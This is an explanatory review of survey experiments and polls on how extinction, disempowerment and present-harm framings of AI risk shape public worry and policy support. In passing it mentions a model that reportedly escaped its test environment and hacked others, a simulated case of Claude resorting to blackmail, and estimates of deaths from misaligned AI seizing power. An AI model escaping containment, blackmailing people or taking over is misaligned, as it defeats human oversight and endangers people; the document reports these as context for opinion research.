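# Survey experiments on how extinction, disempowerment and present-harm framings of AI risk affect public opinion

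## What do these studies compare, and how are they run?

Framing a message or question means choosing which aspect of its subject to emphasize. A campaigner can describe the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) as human extinction, as a world in which people no longer make the decisions that matter, or as a chatbot that harms a child. Researchers, pollsters and campaign groups have tested whether these descriptions change how worried people are, how much regulation they want and what they say they would do about the risk.

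How to describe AI risk became a public argument in 2023. On May 30, several hundred AI scientists, executives and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that hosts the statement, listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and added that the harms people already feel from AI also need attention. Two months earlier, researchers had sharply criticized an open letter calling for a pause in AI development because they thought it favored speculative risks over damage the industry was already doing (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2024). The claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about present harms is now known as the distraction hypothesis.

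People who take the extinction risk seriously also disagree about how to talk about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy group, favors bluntness. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) argued that policymakers will pass strong enough laws only once they understand that smarter-than-human AI with the wrong goals "will kill everyone, including their children". In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), its president Nate Soares cited the warm advance praise for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as evidence that the blunt message works. But the praise came from people who had agreed to read and endorse the book, and nobody was given a softer version for comparison.

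Others question whether "everyone dies" is accurate or persuasive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, and that literal extinction would be about 25% likely. Humans would lose power either way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suspect that the phrase triggers people's defenses against reminders of death, so that they notice the message and then dismiss it. No survey can settle how many people an AI takeover would kill, but researchers can measure how the phrase affects an audience.

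### The three framings

Extinction framing describes AI risk as the death of all or nearly all people, as in "Advanced AI could kill everyone on Earth." Disempowerment framing describes it as a lasting loss of humanity's power to decide its future, whether or not people survive, as in "AI could end up running our economies and governments for good, and people would have no way to take back the decisions." Present-harm framing focuses on harms happening now or soon, such as bias, misinformation, job loss or harm to children, as in "Companies are already replacing staff with AI."

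*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment. It defines extinction as the point when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, and permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, with no realistic means of regaining it, even if people are alive and materially well off. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, through a long series of decisions handed over to machines. Loss of control, meaning AI systems acting in ways that people can no longer direct or stop, is a possible route to both outcomes. "Existential risk" usually covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though some researchers use the term for extinction alone.

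Some survey questions combine extinction and disempowerment. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expects humanity to die out could therefore give the same answer as one who expects it to survive without power.

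The framings are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. "AI could kill everyone" describes a more severe harm than "AI is taking people's jobs", and one that seems further away in time. The personal stakes differ too. Most adults can picture losing a job, and Trippenbach and colleagues point to psychological research in which people engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives. Job loss is also more familiar, since nobody has lived through an AI takeover and what most people know of one comes from films such as *The Terminator*. If the message about jobs moves an audience more, any of these differences could be the reason, or the audience may find it easier to believe.

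Even the difference in time between these risks is not clear-cut. Bristow and colleagues object to the labels "near term" and "long term" because bias and inequality will last for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may do serious damage within a decade.

Researchers can better isolate what causes a difference in answers by changing only one phrase in a question. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave AI researchers one of three similar questions about the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. One version set no time limit, and another added "within the next 100 years". The median answer was 5% for both, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%, respectively. News stories and campaign slogans are harder to vary one element at a time.

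### The designs

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different messages or wordings and compare their answers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three of these in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short lead text. Other groups read five about immediate risks or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then answered the same questions. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

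Participants are assigned to groups at random, so the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and how much they worried about AI beforehand. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the headlines caused the difference. The treatment effect is the gap between the average answer in a message group and the average in the control group. It measures the effect of the headlines as a whole, so it doesn't show which feature of them changed people's answers. It is also measured only among the people who took part. Hoes and Gilardi recruited theirs through Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members signed up to take surveys and are not a random sample of the population.

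The control group's reading matters too, because if it reads nothing, part of the measured effect may come from reading anything at all about AI. A neutral message guards against this. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* included a dummy argument, which was introduced like the real ones as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. The dummy ranked third from last at raising people's estimates of the danger, but third from the top for how compelling people found it. This is a good reason not to treat ratings of how compelling an argument is as a measure of how much it persuades people.

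A simpler kind of experiment, which survey researchers call a split ballot, tests two wordings of one question. NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) describes dividing a sample into two random halves and showing each half a different version of an item. Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’* gives an example from 2019. When Pew asked about "jobs", 60% of respondents said plenty were available locally; when it asked about "good jobs", 48% did. Here too, random assignment means that the wording caused the 12-point gap. But neither half is strictly a control group, since neither wording is a neutral baseline, and we can't tell from the gap which figure is closer to what people "really" think.

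Before-and-after surveys poll one group twice, with no second group for comparison. Kestin and Soares polled the audience of an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares presented the case that AI threatens human extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both polls, and their mean estimate of the risk rose by about six percentage points. The arguments may well have caused the rise, but without a comparison group that heard about something else, it is hard to rule out other causes, such as a wish to be agreeable after an hour with the speaker. Kestin and Soares raise the possibility of social pressure, and note that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

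MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, is a way of ranking messages. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public on AI, wrote 18 messages on six themes and tested them on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Forced choices separate messages that people might all rate eight out of ten, and a score computed from those choices ranks the messages relative to each other. The study had no control group and recorded which messages respondents found compelling, not whether their views changed. The lowest-ranked message might therefore still raise concern in someone who would otherwise have read nothing, while the top one might not change anyone's mind.

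Campaigners also use dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show their moment-by-moment reactions to a script. These tests are good for finding the sentence at which an audience stops believing the speaker, but they are poor evidence of cause, as Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) illustrates. In July, the research firm's script based the case for catastrophic risk on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and conservatives were unmoved. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced those names with the story of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants found the future dangers plausible. Engagious credits the incident, perhaps rightly, but the firm had also added an argument that AI is dehumanizing and an admission that the subject sounds like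 science fiction.

A plain poll asks everyone the same questions. With a good sample, it shows how common an opinion is at that moment, which none of the other designs is built to do. It cannot show what produced the opinion. Comparing two polls does not show this either, even when the wording is identical, because the people and dates can differ. Kestin and Soares collected three such results for the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety statement: 70% of US voters agreed with it in July 2023, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% of their own audience before their talk.

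### What the questions measure

"Concern about AI" can stand for at least seven things, and a message may shift one of them and leave the rest alone.

| Outcome | Typical question or record |
|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood | How likely is this to happen within ten years? |
| Perceived impact | How significant would it be if it happened? |
| Worry | How concerned are you that it will happen? |
| Salience | Which issues are most important to you? |
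| Policy support | Do you favor or oppose this law? |
| Stated intention | Would you sign a petition or contact your representative? |
| Actual behavior | Did the person sign, call, donate or turn up? |

Worry is the most popular measure and the hardest to interpret, because it can reflect either how likely people think a harm is or how bad they think it would be. In 2023, for instance, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Someone who thinks this very unlikely may still be very concerned, given what is at stake. Grace and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers they surveyed called a scenario concerning because it was probable or because it would be terrible. Hoes and Gilardi's first study asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Halfway through their project,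 they came to think that this question mixed likelihood with impact, and added separate questions for each.

People can think a risk is likely and still give it low salience, meaning low importance compared with other issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. This matters to campaigners because, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue, politicians can more easily ignore the public on issues it ranks low.

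Only the outcome in the last row of the table requires much of a respondent. It takes a second to agree that a law sounds sensible or to tell a pollster that one would write to Congress. Actual behavior is harder to observe in an online survey, and a rise in stated intention is at best weak evidence that behavior would change.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose researchers assign 2,000 people at random to two equal groups. The control group reads nothing, and its mean concern is 6.0 on a 10-point scale. The other group reads a warning about extinction, and its mean is 6.3. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the mean, is 2.5 in both groups.

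The treatment effect is 6.3 − 6.0 = 0.3 points. Another random draw of people would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error estimates how much such figures would typically vary:

√(2.5²/1,000 + 2.5²/1,000) = √0.0125 ≈ 0.11

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.3, from about 0.08 to 0.52. If the researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The estimated effect is still small, at about an eighth of the standard deviation of people's answers. With only 100 people in each group, the interval around the same estimate would run from about −0.39 to 0.99, and the researchers could not rule out that the warning did nothing or even lowered concern.

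The p-value expresses the same comparison as the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the message had no effect, here about 0.007. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so about one test in 20 will be significant even when the message has no effect. A team that measures a dozen outcomes and reports only the strongest can therefore report an effect that is due to chance.

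One defense is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so readers can check whether a reported result is one they set out to test. Preregistration does not reduce the false positives that come from testing many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across their three studies. If all 69 were false, we would still expect three or four to produce p-values below 0.05.

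An adjusted p-value therefore corrects for the number of hypotheses tested. The crudest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, used it in a survey of how the public understands AI. With ten tests, a p-value had to be below 0.005 to count as significant. The invented experiment above, with a p-value of 0.007, would have met the threshold as a single test but not as one of ten. Hoes and Gilardi report both raw and adjusted values, which can differ widely. In their second study, people who had read about existential risk rated immediate harms as more likely than the control group did, with a raw p-value of 0.03 and an adjusted p-value of 0.37.

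## How many people fear extinction from AI, and why do the polls disagree?

In US polls from 2026, the share of people who feared extinction from AI ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters. Around the start of June, 27% of registered voters told The Argument that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems might threaten human survival. Much of the gap comes from differences between the questions, though some Americans may also have changed their minds over the summer.

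Two other polls from 2026 fall in between. In a spring poll by YouGov (2026), 45% of adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In mid-September, the London firm Public First polled adults for Politico on how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% saw a moderate one, or 63% in total.

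The earlier polls vary too. YouGov asked its question about concern in April 2023, and in August 2025 it asked people to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list (YouGov, 2025). The Sentience Institute, a research group, asked about extinction in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Another research group, Rethink Priorities, asked Americans that year whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The sample size for the Quinnipiac poll below comes from Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). Quoted words are the pollsters' own, and the rest is paraphrase.

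| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 7–11, 2023; 1,000 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| AIMS | 2023; US adults | Do you agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction? | 47.9% agree |
| Rethink Priorities | 2023; US adults | Do you agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority? | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
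| YouGov | August 14–16, 2025; 1,128 adult citizens | Which of these are "most likely to cause human extinction"? (up to three) | 16% pick robots or AI |
| YouGov | March 31–April 2, 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | Same as April 2023 | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
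| Politico, reported by The Express Tribune | September 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026; 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### How the question changes the answer

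The Politico poll shows a majority only when it includes people who saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Only 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that AI could do so, and 37% thought it either almost certain or a significant risk. People can think a moderate risk is worth guarding against without expecting the outcome. Landymore (2026) reported the same poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, though Public First had not asked about terror. When YouGov asked people that spring to choose from a list of words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared".

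Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% both count people who were very or somewhat concerned. Part of the 28-point gap comes from people who gave no opinion. In the YouGov survey, 18% said they were not sure, compared with about 2% in Quinnipiac's. Leaving these people out gives 54% for YouGov (45 out of 83) and 74% for Quinnipiac (73 out of 98), a gap of 20 points.

The wording probably explains some of the remaining gap. YouGov asked people about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI potentially threatening human survival. People can more easily be concerned about a threat, since humanity might survive it. But Quinnipiac also polled about six months later, after a run of alarming news about AI. Because the wording and the news changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed without a split ballot.

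Asking whether extinction is "likely" explains less of the difference between polls than one might expect. In April 2023, 46% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. The 44% is close to the 47.9% in the AIMS survey and far above the 27% in The Argument's poll three years later. Belief probably didn't fall sharply in between, since YouGov's measure of concern was almost the same in spring 2026 as in 2023.

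The format of the questions may matter more. YouGov's 2023 survey asked respondents to rate nine possible causes of extinction, including AI, after asking how soon humanity might end. AIMS asked whether respondents agreed with a statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. The Argument also polled registered voters, who are older on average than the adult population. In 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. But age can't account for much of the gap, because replacing a tenth of the sample, all under 30, with people over 65 would lower the overall figure by only about three points.

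People who use AI are also more worried. In the same 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. YouGov draws its respondents from an online opt-in panel and does not weight them by AI use. If panel members use AI more than other Americans, YouGov's figures are probably somewhat too high. That would not help explain why Quinnipiac's figure is even higher.

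Naming a cause of extinction also seems to raise concern. In the April 2023 survey, before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% of people said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who worries about nuclear weapons ending humanity has a reason to worry about humanity ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more probable than a general one that includes it. The answers about likelihood are inconsistent in the same way, since 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years from any cause.

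A question that mentions only AI therefore probably produces more concern than people would express unprompted. In June 2025, 43% of YouGov's respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race. Two months later, when YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction, only 16% chose robots or AI. More people chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Both results can be true, since a person can worry about AI and still think three other things more likely to kill everyone.

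The time limit in a question affects the answers too. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% thought so when the period was a thousand years. YouGov's question about concern over AI has no time limit, so a person who expects extinction in the 2030s can give the same answer as one who expects it centuries from now.

Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. YouGov first asked about AI and extinction in a poll of 20,810 adults in early April 2023. Just before that question, respondents read about technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After people on social media and in the press criticized the poll, YouGov ran a second one, the April 2023 poll in the table. It moved the passage to after the extinction question and let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race,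 which 10% did.

The result was 46% both times, which is some evidence that the order of questions was not producing the concern. But the comparison is not an experiment, because YouGov made several changes at once and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the talk of profound risks should have lowered concern, while opening with questions about the end of humanity may have raised it.

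### Has the fear grown since 2023?

YouGov has asked how concerned people are, in nearly identical words, often enough to show a trend. Two of the readings below come from YouGov (2025) and one from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). MarketingProfs, a marketing trade publication, reported the late 2024 figure.

| Fieldwork | Very or somewhat concerned |
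|---|---|
| Early April 2023 (YouGov) | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 (YouGov) | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 (YouGov) | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 (MarketingProfs) | 36% |
| March 2025 (YouGov) | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 (YouGov) | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 (YouGov) | 45% |

A YouGov poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points. The difference between two such polls has a larger margin, because both figures are uncertain:

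√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The ten-point fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is well outside this margin. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 only just exceeds it, and the two-point rise after that is within it. By spring 2026, concern had returned to about its level of three years earlier, even though AI systems had become far more capable. The questions asked before this one differed from poll to poll, so even this series is not perfectly comparable over time.

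Liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, a split that the overall figures don't show. In 2023 the two groups were about equally concerned, at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. The Politico poll also found a partisan gap, with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 seeing at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters.

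The format of the question can reverse this pattern. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. This may be because 56% of Democrats used one of their picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

Most other comparisons over time are misleading. YouGov's 46% from 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% from 2026 come from different pollsters, questions and samples, so the gap is not good evidence that fear grew. The same problem affects the apparent drop from the AIMS survey's 47.9% to The Argument's 27%.

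There may still have been a real increase in fear of extinction in September 2026. As Landymore reports, a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. Public First began polling for Politico within days. About half of its respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

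Even if the warnings raised people's fear of extinction, they seem to have had little effect on what people expected from AI in daily life. In a Quinnipiac University poll at the end of September, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same share as in March.

### Extinction compared with other worries

In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, more people worried about each of 15 other possible results of AI than about extinction. Each respondent rated ten of the 15. Deepfakes and the erosion of privacy each concerned 81%, the replacement of human jobs 76% and the creation of harmful weapons 72%. The lowest figure was 65%, for AI reinforcing society's biases, still 20 points above extinction. The gap was similar in the share who were very concerned, at 37% for bias and 18% for extinction. Uncertainty can't explain this, since about as many people were unsure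 about bias as about extinction.

YouGov got a similar result a few weeks earlier in a survey about technology in general. 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development.

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. It came behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and just ahead of an act of God and an asteroid.

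People also distinguish between what AI might do by itself and what other people might do with it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to choose, so those who didn't pick autonomous AI may still have worried about it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Neither question is about extinction, because AI can harm many people without ending humanity.

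People's backgrounds are a poor predictor of how much they worry about AI. Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes psychology research and decision-making tools, asked people about 16 concerns over AI, and its statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in how worried they were. Only spirituality and being a woman had more than a negligible effect, and both effects were small. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. This need not conflict with YouGov's finding about liberals, since Clearer Thinking measured concern across all 16 issues. People worried least, by a clear margin, about the possible suffering of AI systems.

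### Why so few treat it as a political priority

In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% (about 9% of the whole sample) said that other priorities mattered more, which doesn't necessarily mean they dismissed the danger. Those who agreed didn't necessarily expect extinction either, since people can support making the risk a global priority while thinking it quite small.

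The gap between belief and priority was much wider in The Argument's poll. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and that 25% thought it likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who thought it likely. Among all voters, 6% ranked AI in their top two. These figures are rounded, so the comparison is approximate, but voters who thought AI would probably end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than voters overall to make it a political priority.

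The Argument went too far with its headline that these voters "don't care". Respondents could choose only two issues, so some might have ranked AI third. Others may not have thought about the question until the pollster asked it, so their answer of "likely" was little more than a guess. The poll can't separate these two groups, but a campaigner would need to know which is larger, because people with a settled belief might respond to a reason to act on it, while people who were guessing would first have to be persuaded.

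Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will remain theoretical to voters until AI affects their own lives. As evidence, The Argument points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing, which it describes as the two most exposed to AI. This is suggestive at best, since voters may have other reasons to protect factory jobs.

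YouGov's spring survey offers better support. 61% of respondents expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. 76% were concerned about AI replacing human jobs, while only 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to it. 74% said neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work or pay because of AI. If most people see even job losses as something that happens to others, it is not surprising that they seldom list extinction among their top issues.

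Opinions like these can change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI matter to voters in the same way. The Argument finished its poll three months before the warnings of September 2026, so AI may already rank higher.

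## Does hearing the case for extinction risk make people more worried?

Hearing the case for extinction risk usually makes people somewhat more worried. Most experiments with a control group found a modest increase. The largest figures come from studies without a control group, including one in which 79% of participants said about three minutes of reading had made them more concerned.

### Experiments with a control group

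The most direct test comes from an Oxford master's dissertation, whose author randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful version covered only the danger, the hopeful one concentrated on promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

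Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% chose the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. Readers of the fearful article were also only a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating. Participants found the fearful article less credible than the other two, which might have limited its effect.

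The fearful article's advantage depended on the question. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The fearful article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers of either the fearful or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks, but these effects were small.

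The dissertation attributes the hopeful article's effect on support for regulation partly to readers' belief that regulation would work. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves, because the author randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs and emotions that people reported after reading them. People who expect regulation to work may differ in other ways from those who don't. The study also used only one article for each tone, so a difference between the articles other than fear or hope could explain the results. The author admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

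In a larger set of experiments, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk also raised readers' assessment of that risk. More recently, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer material of the kind people might find for themselves. Their paper, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little sign that it does. To check that their survey could detect a change at all, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet containing extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic study in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail in a simulation. The other groups read neutral explainers about chatbots or recommendation systems.

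The 97 people who read the warnings rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower afterwards on a five-point scale, while the average rating among readers of the neutral explainers rose by about 0.1. The difference between these changes, about half a point, is the better estimate of the warnings' effect. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points in the warning group and rose by nearly 0.2 in the others. These were the only two of 13 outcomes on which the warning group's change remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Hou and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which removed 3% of the warning group but about 10% of the others, so the groups may have been slightly less alike than when they were first assigned.

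Hou and colleagues' results on loss of control show why a comparison group matters. Participants rated their agreement with three statements before reading and with three different, more extreme ones afterwards. For example, one of the earlier statements was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while one of the later ones was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among people who had read the warnings, but by between 0.29 and 0.75 points in the other groups, so the warnings may well have raised concern. The researchers tested only the change within the warning group, and the result was inconclusive.

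Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an early test, from years before ChatGPT. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, asked about 3,000 readers to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous. The fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names from the essays. He chose the main outcome in advance, which was readers' answer to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" on a scale from 1 to 10.

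Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. Readers also became slightly more inclined to think that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity (from 6.4 to 6.8) and that a hostile one would defeat humans (from 6.8 to 7.1). All four AI essays left readers more concerned than the placebo did, with no significant differences among the four.

The half-point figure is the change from before to after reading. Alexander does not give a number for the gap between the AI essays and the placebo, but it must have been under a point, since all five groups ended with averages between 5 and 6. Assigning essays by a digit in readers' birth dates works almost as well as random assignment, because the digit has nothing to do with their views on AI. A bigger worry, raised by one commenter, is that readers could tell whether their essay was meant to persuade them about AI and might have gone along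 with it to please a blogger they liked. They were also an unusual audience, as about 60% already knew the debate fairly well.

AI experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers, and randomly assigned each to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or a neutral *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI. Agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" shifted slightly toward greater concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Field suggests that experts hold robust worldviews that resist new arguments. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per article, so the survey could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Hou and colleagues found.

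### Before and after, with no control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential threats, tested news articles and videos in two rounds. In the first, in December 2022, 500 American and Dutch participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read or watched one item and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

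Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction, both before and after. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% moved AI up their list or added it. This is weaker evidence than the change in probability, because someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will easily think of AI when asked for causes of extinction, whether or not the video was convincing. The percentages also leave out people who moved AI down or dropped it, so they are not net changes. If people's lists vary a little each time they write them, some would move AI up by chance.

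In the second round, in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven news items on 350 Americans, 50 for each, and this time also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The average rose by 0.7 points after a Fox News video and by 1.5 after an article in *The Economist* or a CNN interview. Estimates of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for AI development to be shut down.

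These rises in concern are larger than the half point in the Slate Star Codex experiment, but they don't show that news stories persuade better than long essays. The audiences and questions differed, and the news tests had no comparison group that read something unrelated. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect, since over 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time* to some degree, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in content. The Fox News video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, which is a very different message from Yudkowsky's.

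### The Harvard event

Kestin and Soares used a similar design with a live audience. On March 11, 2026, Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. He and Kestin then talked for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin objected, among other things, that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience answered the same questions on their phones before and after.

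Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median makes the change look bigger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median could only stay where it was or jump to another midpoint, so a fairly small number of people changing their answers was enough to raise it by 20 points.

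These estimates were also conditional, since people were told to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expected governments to step in could answer 70% and still think the actual risk was much lower.

The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%, or two more people. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%. People also became more confident in their estimates of the risk, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

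Newcomers to the subject moved the most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

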